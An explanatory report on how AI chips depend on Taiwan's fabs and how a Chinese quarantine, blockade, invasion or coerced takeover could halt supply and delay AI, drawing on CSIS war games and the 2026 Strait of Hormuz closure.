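# Conflict over Taiwan, the loss of advanced chips, and which causes matter more if AI is delayed

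## How AI chips are made, and why Taiwan matters

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. One company there, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, meaning logic chips made with the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production. Nearly every chip that trains or runs a large AI system passes through the island at some stage. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade or a war could therefore cut off most new compute (the calculating capacity available for training and running AI) and delay AI by months or years.

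Some people who choose between causes, such as preventing nuclear war or making AI safe, ask whether the chance that a conflict over Taiwan will delay AI should change where they put their effort. The answer depends partly on politics and partly on how and where companies make AI chips.

### From design to data center

An AI chip begins as a design in software. The leading designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American companies. Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic, is about 86%, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026). Engineers arrange a chip's billions of transistors with specialized design tools, and three companies hold 74% of the market for these tools. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) found that firms headquartered in the United States take 68% of the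 combined revenue from design tools and licensed circuit blocks.

None of the four designers owns a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. They send their designs to foundries, companies that make chips for others. TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung came second with about 6%.

Inside the fab, a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch material away or add new material, and the process repeats for dozens of layers. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometers (nm). The number once described the size of features on the chip but is now largely a marketing label, and newer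 processes have smaller numbers. AI accelerators for data centers are made with 3, 4 and 5 nm processes, all of which need EUV, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. TSMC does nearly all of the world's leading-edge fabrication in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). However, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's first fab in Arizona is now increasing its output of 4 nm chips.

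The processor needs memory that can supply it with data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips and comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The largest has about 57% of the market. HBM is the only major part of an AI chip that doesn't come mainly from Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory made up about half of what the big designers spent on chip components at the start of 2024, and about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

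Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring that gives them many short connections. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Nvidia's top Blackwell chips combine two large processor dies (each a single piece cut from a wafer) with eight stacks of memory. TSMC does about 90% of this work worldwide, and in late 2025 all of its CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, as I-Connect007 reported. Blackwell dies made at the Arizona fab therefore had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging, and this was still the case in July 2026, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. TSMC plans to have its own first packaging plant in Arizona by 2029,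 according to TrendForce.

In the last stage, assembly, workers mount the chips on boards, put the boards into servers, and fill racks with servers, cables and cooling equipment. Taiwanese companies are prominent here too. AMD's Helios system relies on companies including Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Assembly doesn't require EUV machines or years of process tuning, so it is probably the easiest stage to move.

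An accelerator needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many accelerators companies can build. According to Epoch AI's data, the scarcest part was packaging from late 2024 to early 2025, and then memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

### How large Taiwan's share is

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from about 60% to 97%. They are from different dates and use different definitions of "advanced". Most measure capacity, which the OECD defines as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of the type of chip or how many of the chips work.

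The familiar 92% comes from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), who wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group. The same two organizations produced the 2024 study, which has a newer count, and Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research unit, drew on that study for its own estimate. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers a narrower range of processes. Electronics360 (2024) published a count that covers a wider range but includes only foundries, so it leaves out companies that make only their own chips.

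| Taiwan's share | What the analysts measured | Date of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2019 | Varas and colleagues |
| 69% | Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 62% | Capacity for the most advanced logic | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
| About 85% | Logic capacity at 5 nm | Early 2020s | CSET |
| 68% | Foundry capacity at roughly 16/14 nm and below | 2024 | Electronics360 |
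| About 90% | CoWoS packaging (TSMC's share as a company) | 2025 | Akimitsu |

The drop in Taiwan's share from 92% to 69% in three years probably overstates the real change. South Korea's share rose from 8% to 31% over the same period. Samsung did build new capacity, but a change that large in so short a time suggests that the analysts also changed how they counted. Akimitsu, writing in August 2026, still gives the older figure of 92% for leading-edge fabs, relying on a source from 2021.

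The totals also depend on how processes are labelled. Intel had no capacity below 10 nm in the 2022 count, apparently because the analysts classed its "Intel 7" process as 10 nm, its name before Intel renamed it, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Taiwan's lead is also considerably smaller with a looser cut-off. Below 20 nm, the OECD found capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan in September 2025, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China.

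US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the highest figure for Taiwan's share, 97% of "high-end chips", at Davos in January 2026, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent*. He did not define "high-end". The figure is about right for AI chips but too high for all advanced logic chips.

The 62% figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity is a fair guide to what phones, computers and the wider economy would lose at first, but the immediate loss of AI chips would be above 90%. In principle, fabs elsewhere have more than enough capacity to make every AI processor if they turned phone and computer makers away. They hold the other 38%, and the four big American designers used only about 11% of the global total in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But a design for TSMC's process cannot be made in a Samsung or Intel fab without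 extensive rework; the OECD notes that process technologies are not interchangeable even at the same nominal size. The dies would also still need advanced packaging, most of which is in Taiwan. The spare logic capacity is shrinking too, because Nvidia's next generation moves to 3 nm, where AI will take a larger part of the available wafers.

### What a fab needs to keep running

A fab runs day and night, and a wafer spends months inside it. Fabs need constant power because an interruption can ruin wafers at every stage. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's total consumption, according to Epoch AI. The island generates 30 to 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which has to arrive by ship.

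Materials also come from far away. Varas and colleagues found that fabrication can take as many as 300 inputs, from raw wafers to specialty gases, and more than 50 classes of equipment. Japanese firms lead in several specialty chemicals, and makers of the most advanced light-sensitive coatings hesitate to produce them far from their main plants, partly because they fear losing trade secrets. Helium, which cools the wafers, comes from a few places, and the Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's total. The machines contain lasers, optics and control chips from hundreds of suppliers. They need spare parts, software and regular servicing by engineers from ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts.

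These inputs cost little compared with what the chips sell for, so the danger of losing them is easy to misjudge. Akimitsu cites a standard result in economics: if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ × 1%. When θ is close to zero, the input's price hardly affects the product's cost. TSMC spent around $3 billion on power in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, and could absorb a doubling. Epoch AI used the same reasoning in April 2026, when war had closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. It judged that AI chipmakers would probably keep going because they could outbid other buyers. But if ships cannot reach the port, chipmakers cannot get the input at any price, and production stops even though the input accounts for almost none of the chips' cost.

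Chip production outside Taiwan also depends on the island. In its model of a war, Bloomberg Economics assumes that losing Taiwanese materials and packaging would worsen the chip shortage in China and elsewhere, beyond the effect of Taiwan's own fabs shutting down. The clearest example is the Arizona fab that makes Blackwell dies, which could survive a war undamaged and still have nowhere to send them for packaging.

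### The dispute over the island

The dispute over Taiwan dates from the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communist Party won the mainland and the defeated Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan, which the People's Republic has never governed. Beijing regards the island as part of China and unification as a national task still to be completed. President Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification, and in May 2026 he warned US President Donald Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Bloomberg Economics judges that Xi considers the earlier policy of economic incentives a failure and has turned to pressure, with more military activity around the island and a campaign to win over the governments that still recognize Taipei. He also sees Taiwan drifting away, since its voters keep electing a traditionally pro-independence party and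 most residents tell pollsters that they are Taiwanese rather than Chinese.

Taipei rejects Beijing's claim, but President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party has largely stopped short of seeking formal independence. The party says it wants to keep the status quo, under which Taiwan governs itself as a democracy without declaring a new state. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, favors more engagement with Beijing. It controls the legislature and has resisted larger defense budgets. Many voters would also rather spend on social programs than on the military.

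The United States broke off official relations with Taipei in 1979 to open them with Beijing. It has since avoided any explicit commitment to fight for the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter Beijing from attacking, because the United States might intervene, and to deter Taipei from declaring independence, because it might not. Trump suggested in his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its protection, but in office he has returned to strategic ambiguity in public. Some people hope that the chips themselves protect Taiwan as a "silicon shield", but the Council on Foreign Relations considers this hope misplaced.

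### The argument in four steps

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that beat every expert at every exam would not meet this definition until it had changed workplaces, laboratories and governments on that scale.

The case for shifting effort between causes goes as follows.

1. A conflict over Taiwan may come before transformative AI. It could be a quarantine, in which China inspects or selectively stops ships and aircraft bound for the island and presents this as law enforcement. It could be a blockade, an attempt to stop most or all traffic, by force if needed. Or it could be an invasion.
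2. The conflict would bring an outage, a period in which Taiwan supplies few or no advanced chips to the rest of the world.
3. The outage would set AI back by years. The compute stock, all the AI chips already installed, could go on working, but the compute flow, the new capacity that companies add each year, would shrink. The AI delay is how much later a given level of AI arrives than it would have without the conflict.
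4. In such a world some causes would deserve more effort than they get now. A cause may gain because the conflict itself makes its problem worse, which is the danger effect. It may also gain because transformative AI arrives later, so that its benefits last longer before AI changes the problem, which is the delay effect.

Doubts about the individual steps compound. Suppose someone gives even odds to a conflict before transformative AI, to that conflict causing a long outage, and to such an outage delaying AI by years. They should then put the whole sequence at one in eight. That may still be enough to act on if the stakes are high and few people are working on the problem. The case for acting also doesn't rest only on a long delay. Someone who expects a delay of only a few months can still believe that a war between China and the United States would raise the risk of nuclear war, and can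 support work on that risk for this reason alone.

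## How a quarantine or blockade would stop chip production

China could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging its fabs, because they run on imported fuel. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025) reports that almost half of Taiwan's electricity comes from liquefied natural gas (LNG) and another 30% from coal. Epoch AI's lower figure for gas may come from older data, since Taiwan has been replacing coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables.

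Gas is also the hardest fuel for Taiwan to store, because it must be kept cold enough to stay liquid. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), a war-game study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Taiwan's stocks at 12 days of gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. The large oil stock helps less than its size suggests, because power plants normally use very little of Taiwan's oil. The three main LNG terminals and the coal port at Taichung are all on the west coast, facing China.

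### Quarantine, blockade and exercise

The difference between a quarantine and a blockade is partly legal. A blockade is an act of war against an enemy state and has to apply to ships of all countries. A quarantine is selective. President Kennedy used the word in 1962, when the US Navy set out to stop only offensive weapons from reaching Cuba. Since China claims Taiwan, it would probably call its operation a quarantine, a health inspection or law enforcement rather than a blockade. Retired Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that Beijing could use such terms however military its actions were.

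In a quarantine, most goods still get in and out of Taiwan. The Chinese coast guard stops some ships, perhaps only those bound for one port, and lets others continue after an inspection. Taiwan's trade with China continues. China could still threaten chipmakers by singling out LNG tankers for long delays. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so inspections at sea don't affect them. Inspections of aircraft would be more serious, since American companies would be very unlikely to let their newest processors pass through a Chinese airport.

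A blockade would stop most shipping, much of it before any fighting began. Nearly all marine insurance excludes losses from a war between China and the United States, so shipowners would keep away. Only ships controlled by Taiwan and its partners would still make the trip. China might exempt its own trade with the island, which accounts for 37% of Taiwan's non-energy imports, because Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips. China could then keep receiving chips that the rest of the world could not get.

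Cancian's team judged that chip production could continue for a while in a blockade, because the materials are neither heavy nor bulky. But fabs would need priority for electricity and water, and planes would have to be able to fly the finished chips out. Some of the chemicals and gases fabs use are too hazardous for ordinary civilian flights, so governments would have to waive the safety rules or send military aircraft.

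Planes can't replace the fuel, though. Just to keep the population alive, an airlift would need about 860 flights a day and nearly all of America's long-range military transport. Natural gas is difficult or impossible to fly in, so even with an airlift, electricity might fall to 20% of normal. If China were willing to attack transport planes or the airports, both the airlift and chip exports would end.

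An exercise could also gradually turn into a quarantine, and China has already practised parts of such an operation. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, China fired missiles into the waters around the island. It rehearsed a blockade as part of an exercise in October 2024, and in April 2025 it simulated attacks on ports and energy sites, particularly LNG terminals. As long as an exercise remains a drill, ships steer around it, fuel arrives a little late, and chips leave by air as usual.

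Singleton and colleagues played out the transition in a summer 2025 exercise called "Energy Siege". In it, China moved from large military drills and pressure on LNG suppliers to rotating coast guard patrols. The China team persuaded Qatar to delay some cargoes under harmless pretexts and spread rumors of blackouts. It let gas flow freely to Japan to signal that countries staying out of the dispute would be safe. No other team challenged China directly. The American team offered to replace the missing gas within 24 to 72 hours, but wanted Taiwanese investment in return.

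In this scenario, fabs would keep running as long as replacement cargoes arrived. The scenario is dangerous because it has no clear start. Taiwan's gas stock could be shrinking while other governments were still debating whether a crisis had begun. China also would not have to stop all trade. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* judges that losing even half of the island's trade would do serious harm, especially if most of the missing cargo were fuel.

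### What the war games found

The 26 games in *Lights Out?* are set in 2028. In each, China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Taiwan always resists, and the rules exclude nuclear weapons. Cancian's team defined four levels of escalation for each side.

China can

1. board and seize ships with its coast guard and maritime militia, without opening fire;
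2. attack ships with submarines and mines;
3. attack ships and their escorts openly, but only at sea within the zone;
4. fight a wider war, with strikes on Taiwan, American forces and possibly Japan.

On the other side,

1. Taiwan keeps its forces in and near its own waters;
2. Taiwan attacks Chinese forces anywhere in the zone that board or attack ships;
3. the United States joins the fight inside the zone;
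4. the United States also strikes outside the zone, including the Chinese mainland.

In 21 games the team fixed both escalation levels in advance and played 20 one-week turns. Each turn, they worked out how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how much fuel and cargo they delivered. They then subtracted what the island used and calculated how much electricity it could still produce. In the other five games, about 50 outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, chose how far to escalate over three to five weeks.

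The team reported losses, deliveries and electricity rather than winners, because a blockade ends when one side gives up and nobody knows when that would be. In every scenario, Taiwan's gas ran out in about 10 days. Without fresh supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. The results below are from games with no special preparations.

| China's level | Other side's level | Electricity in Taiwan |
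|---|---|---|
| Boarding | Taiwan near its own waters | Below 50% from about week 9; 13% of ships get through |
| Boarding | Taiwan throughout the zone | Lowest point 61%; back to normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan near its own waters | About 30% from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan throughout the zone | About 80% for six weeks, then one-third by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | United States inside the zone | 100% from week 7 |
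| Open attacks at sea | United States inside the zone | Back to normal by week 13 |
| Wider war | United States inside the zone | Zero in week 5, then never above 10% |
| Wider war | Wider war | Still below normal in week 20 |

Taiwan can defeat the Chinese coast guard on its own, but not the Chinese navy. Without American forces, submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan, even when Taiwan did all it could and the United States supplied weapons as it has for Ukraine. Few crews would volunteer for such a trip. With American forces, most of the ships got through, but losses were heavy. When both sides fought openly but stayed inside the zone, the United States lost 25 warships and 206 fighter aircraft, and China lost 684 fighters and all 40 of its available submarines. In the wider war, Taiwan and its partners had more than 20,000 casualties and China more than 13,000.

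The bottom rows of the table matter most for chips. When China bombed the power system, fuel supply no longer limited electricity output. In the game where electricity fell to zero, cargo deliveries were back to normal by week 11, but the island could not turn the fuel into electricity. The team replayed this game assuming that each bomb did half as much damage to the grid and that repairs went twice as fast, and electricity then averaged about 75%. Both assumptions may be optimistic, but the large difference suggests that the state of the grid could matter as much to the fabs as the outcome at sea.

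### From empty gas tanks to idle fabs

Cancian's team also calculated how long fuel stocks alone could sustain Taiwan in a total blockade, in which nothing reaches the island, even from China. For two weeks the stocks keep power close to normal. In week 3 gas runs out and electricity falls to 73% of normal. The government orders people to save power and lets companies run private generators on oil. Other factories cut their output by half as they run out of materials, but the fabs keep running. In week 9 coal runs out and electricity falls to 24%. Homes have power for 12 hours a day, and nearly all manufacturing stops, including chips. When oil runs out in week 21, only emergency services still get reliable power.

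On these assumptions, a total blockade stops the fabs in about two months, though the time depends heavily on what Taiwan does beforehand. If Taiwan has two more weeks of fuel in storage and a rationing plan ready, chip production falls to half in week 12 and most of the economy shuts down by week 18. If its grid relies more on gas and has no nuclear power, severe cuts begin in week 3 and most activity stops in week 7.

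Taiwan's grid has moved closer to the second one. The main calculation includes the island's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025 while the team was finishing its work. The plant supplied about 6% of Taiwan's electricity, so without it the 24% in week 9 would be about 18%.

News reports on the study often gave a single number. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reported that electricity might fall to 20% of normal and that all manufacturing, including computer chips, would then stop. The 20% comes from the team's analysis of an airlift, and results in the games ranged from zero to 100%. But 20% is also a threshold in the team's model. In the model, factories that make chips and other electronics keep 56% of their usual power when electricity falls to 40% of normal, but only 8% when it falls to 20%, and almost all chip production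 then stops.

Singleton and colleagues expect trouble sooner. They estimate that the grid would lose half its capacity if China cut off almost all LNG deliveries. The CSIS calculation puts the loss at 27%, probably because Cancian's team assumed that coal and oil would move from other industries to power generation and that private generators would help. If those substitutes failed, the government would have to choose between supplying homes and supplying factories in the third week of a blockade instead of the ninth.

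Both the CSIS model and Epoch AI put fabs ahead of other industry for electricity, with good reason. Chips are Taiwan's most valuable product and one of the main reasons other countries have to care what happens to it. In the early weeks, fabs would also need only a small share of the remaining electricity. If supply fell to 73% of normal, TSMC's usual 8% of Taiwan's electricity would be 11% of what was left. At 24%, it would be a third, at a time when homes had power for half the day. Taiwan's government depends on public willingness to resist, so it could hardly keep that up for long. It could keep some fabs at full power and close others, since a fab can't run on half a day's electricity, but Taiwan would then make only a fraction of its usual chips.

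Taiwan might also use the fabs to win foreign support. In "Energy Siege", the Taiwan team told foreign customers that Chinese pressure could cause a chip shortage, hoping they would press their own governments to act. The risk was that Beijing would call this economic hostage-taking and that customers would start to doubt Taiwan as a supplier.

Fabs would recover more slowly than the power supply. Engineers would have to recalibrate the machines, possibly without help from foreign specialists, and a new wafer then takes months to pass through the fab. The CSIS model leaves out this delay because it ties chip output to each week's electricity. Suppose the fabs stop in week 9, power returns in week 13, the restart takes four weeks and a wafer needs three months. Chips would start to come out again soon after week 17 if the half-finished wafers survive, but only around week 30 if they don't.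 In the second case, a month without power would stop deliveries for about five months.

When coal stocks run down, engineers can see the shortage coming, shut a fab in an orderly way and save much of what is inside. An attack on the grid would give them no chance to do this.

### The test in the Strait of Hormuz

War in the Middle East tested part of this chain in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Taiwan depended on the Middle East for about a third of its fuel and on Qatar for most of its helium, Parmy Olson wrote in a Taipei Times column that March. An Iranian drone attack had just reduced helium production at Qatar's main gas complex, and Olson warned that chip output might take months to recover.

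Epoch AI expected in April that chipmakers would outbid other buyers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. By one outside estimate, a year-long closure might raise European prices to nearly four times their prewar level. Epoch AI judged that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. Even a tenfold rise would bring TSMC's power bill to less than 30% of its revenue, and the company's operating margin was above 50%. TSMC could also pass the cost on to Nvidia, which keeps 70 to 75% of the price of its chips after production costs.

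The same reasoning applied to helium. The world had lost the third of its supply that came from the Gulf, but chipmakers used only about a quarter of the world's helium and could outbid most other buyers. Epoch AI was less sure about helium, and noted that South Korea had said its reserves would last until June. It also thought that governments would step in before the fabs ran short. Taiwan said an unnamed major LNG producer had promised it supplies, and the United States had its own reasons to keep the chips coming.

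The closure then lasted far longer than people hoped after the two-week ceasefire of April 8. An agreement between the United States and Iran took effect in June, and Saudi, Qatari and Emirati cargoes began to move again, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026). But Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* reported that tanker traffic was down 90% by late August. On October 22, hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026) counted an average of 3.1 commercial ships a day, compared with about 85 before the crisis.

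Such counts are too low because they leave out ships that switch off their transponders. Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off in September, according to *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026). *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that traffic was still about 65% below normal in mid-November, although oil markets had begun to recover.

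Taiwan went without much of its usual gas for months. In June its state energy company, CPC, expected the first Qatari LNG to arrive in early September, and only if the strait reopened in time (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Yet the fabs evidently kept running. TSMC could hardly have taken three-quarters of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter if its main plants had shut down, and the memory shortage that limited AI chip production had begun before the war. Epoch AI's forecast has held up well so far.

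The survival of Taiwan's fabs through the closure does not show that they could survive a blockade. The island stores less than two weeks of gas, so it got through those months because other tankers kept arriving. Taiwan could still bid for the other four-fifths of the world's LNG. A blockade would barely reduce world supply, but it would cut Taiwan off from nearly all of it, however much its chipmakers offered to pay.

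High prices would still help somewhat in a blockade by attracting smugglers. Cancian's team assumed that smugglers might bring in about one bulk carrier or one small container ship a day if the blockade was loose enough. Those ships could carry chemicals, spare parts and some coal, but not gas, which needs special ships that smugglers would struggle to get. A quarantine would be closer to what happened at Hormuz. If China delayed some tankers and let others through, fuel would become scarce and expensive but still arrive, and chipmakers' ability to pay more for it would matter again.

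### Would a blockade last long enough?

A blockade that ended within a few weeks would probably not stop the fabs, because the stocks would outlast it. The war games give reasons to expect a short blockade. In the game where China used only its coast guard and militia and Taiwan fought back, Taiwan destroyed most of the Chinese vessels within weeks. When the United States joined the fight against submarines and mines, electricity was back to 100% by week 7, before the coal could run out.

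China would also suffer heavy losses in trade, ships and lives. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, argued on the CSIS panel that a blockade would use up a lot of China's military strength for unclear gains. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba lasted about a month and ended without an exchange of fire between American and Soviet ships.

But the losing side in a blockade may escalate rather than retreat. After Taiwan sank the coast guard's ships, China had to either give up or send its navy. The United States faced a similar choice when submarines sank Taiwan's supply ships, since it had to fight or let Taiwan make concessions. Cancian's team found this kind of pressure on at least one side in nearly every scenario. That makes the quick victories in the table less reassuring, because they show only what happens if the losing side accepts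 its loss.

Two of the five free-play games, in which players made their own choices, ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam. In a third, the United States refused to escort convoys and instead stopped Chinese shipping at distant straits such as Malacca, while Taiwan's electricity and imports fell to low levels. The other two moved towards a settlement. One stopped during ceasefire talks, and in the other China and Japan agreed to jointly escort ships to Taiwan.

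Naval forces exchanged fire in all five. Most teams were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each perceived escalation with a small one of their own, which the other side often misread.

The games show that experienced people, starting from the same situation, can end up anywhere from a joint escort to strikes on each other's territory. Two of the five games led to war, but that doesn't mean the chance of war is 40%, because the sample is tiny, nobody from China took part, and the organizers told players to make the most effective moves they could, not to guess what real governments would do. The Taiwanese players refused to discuss any concessions to China.

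Escalation to a general war would be worse for the fabs than a long quarantine or blockade. China could cut off their power within days by bombing the grid, and the fighting would put the buildings at risk.

The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz also suggests that a quarantine or blockade could outlast Taiwan's seven-week supply of coal. Iran has a far weaker navy than China, and it faced the United States directly. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June both seemed likely to reopen the strait. But in late November, nine months after the war began, attacks on ships were increasing even as tanker traffic rose, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026).

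## If Taiwan's fabs are destroyed, idle or captured

An invasion, or a settlement that Taiwan accepts under threat, could leave the island's fabs in one of three conditions. The fighting could wreck them. They could survive but stand idle for lack of power, parts or staff. Or they could keep running under Chinese control, with Beijing deciding who gets the chips. The outcome could vary by site, since TSMC has large fabs in the north, center and south of the island.

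| Condition of the fabs | What production would need | Rough length of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecked | New buildings and machines, and engineers to tune them | Three to five years for a single fab, longer for all of them |
| Intact but idle | Steady power, imported parts and materials, staff | As long as the cause lasts, plus up to about half a year |
| Running under Chinese control | Foreign suppliers and cooperative staff | None if Beijing keeps selling abroad; otherwise as long as it refuses |

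Idle fabs are the easiest to recover. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant needed about six weeks to get back to normal, even though its staff and suppliers were available. Taiwan's fabs would restart in worse conditions, and new wafers would then take months to process.

Wrecked fabs take years to replace, largely because of the machines. TechPowerUp (2025) puts equipment at well over two-thirds of the cost of producing a wafer, and labor at less than 2%. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. If a war destroyed 150 EUV machines in Taiwan, replacing them at that rate would take more than three years of ASML's entire output, leaving none for other chipmakers. ASML could expand, but its suppliers would have to expand too.

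### What an invasion would leave behind

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Heginbotham, Cancian and Cancian, 2023), the best-known public study of an invasion, reports 24 runs of a CSIS war game in which China lands troops on Taiwan in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. In most games, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces defeated the landing, and Taiwan kept its self-government. But those forces lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy.

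In the usual outcome, China doesn't get the fabs, but nobody else gets many chips either. Task & Purpose's *War game shows just how brutal China's battle for Taiwan would be* reported that even when Taiwan's ground forces held off the attackers, the island's transport and basic services suffered massive damage. A fab that survived such a war untouched would still have no reliable power or working port, so three or four weeks of fighting could cause an outage of a year or more.

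China might also destroy the fabs deliberately. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* says that if only the United States had AI that would give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC with missiles, without invading. The industry analyst Aasholm outlines how China could gain from destroying Taiwan's whole chip industry, though he has seen no sign of such a plan.

The main objection to both arguments is that China would hurt itself. It still receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. But that deterrent may be weakening. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips designed by companies such as Huawei and Alibaba. A ban would give China less to lose if Taiwan's fabs were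 destroyed. The Council takes the proposal as evidence that Beijing isn't after the fabs, since a government that hoped to seize them would be unlikely to reduce its companies' reliance on them.

### Could China run captured fabs?

In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would make its factories inoperable. Hunter (2023) reports in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* that Liu's reason was TSMC's constant dependence on foreign suppliers. Liu had an obvious interest in telling Beijing that an invasion would not gain it working fabs. But Chris Miller, author of the history *Chip War*, has no such interest and agrees that the fabs would be extraordinarily hard to run without imported goods and maintenance.

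A captured fab would need its staff as much as its parts. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview from 2022, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association points out that ASML's engineers work alongside TSMC's, and doubts ASML would keep sending them after an invasion. He also thinks Taiwan's value lies mainly in its engineers, and that China would have to win them over to get any benefit from the buildings. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, add that many Taiwanese executives are American citizens or have children who are. These executives might refuse to work for a company controlled by Beijing. Ordinary workers could take less care, and even a small loss of precision could ruin a fab's output.

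This argument is strong for the most advanced chips but weaker for the rest. China has experienced chip engineers at SMIC, its largest foundry, and makes some of the equipment and materials for older processes. It could probably restart some captured lines within a few years. The most advanced lines would be much harder to restart because they depend on ASML's EUV machines, which export controls already keep out of China.

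The argument also assumes that the suppliers' governments would maintain sanctions. In a report on Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them up. China is a much larger trading partner than Russia, and several countries friendly to the United States never joined the sanctions on Russia. A government that cut off TSMC's supplies would also cut off its own companies' chips. Politicians might accept that while Taiwanese cities were being bombed, but it would be harder to defend two years later, with car factories idle and Beijing offering to sell them chips.

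### A takeover without an invasion

Collins and Erickson built a scenario around this weakness. In May 2027 China begins months of intermittent live-fire exercises around Taiwan. It orders planes to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou on the mainland, and ships to stop for inspection. Insurers warn shipowners away, most air cargo stops, and food and fuel run low. But Xi personally assures the main suppliers and customers of Taiwan's chipmakers that their shipments are safe, and that shipments of coal and gas for the power plants that serve the fabs are safe too.

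By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. China's state chip fund and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC then offer to buy 51% of the company. At that valuation, the stake would cost about $153 billion, which a Chinese state fund could afford. Beijing will protect all traffic to and from the island if TSMC and Taipei accept, but the exercises may go on for weeks or months if they refuse.

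In this scenario the fabs keep running, so Liu's argument doesn't apply. There has been no invasion to horrify the world, ASML's engineers are still at work, and chips are still leaving the island. Washington would have to start the embargo itself, against a company that the American technology industry relies on. Collins and Erickson expect American companies and allied governments to resist that. They point out that the United States had avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for over a year because it feared the cost at home, and TSMC matters several times more to the American economy than Russian oil does.

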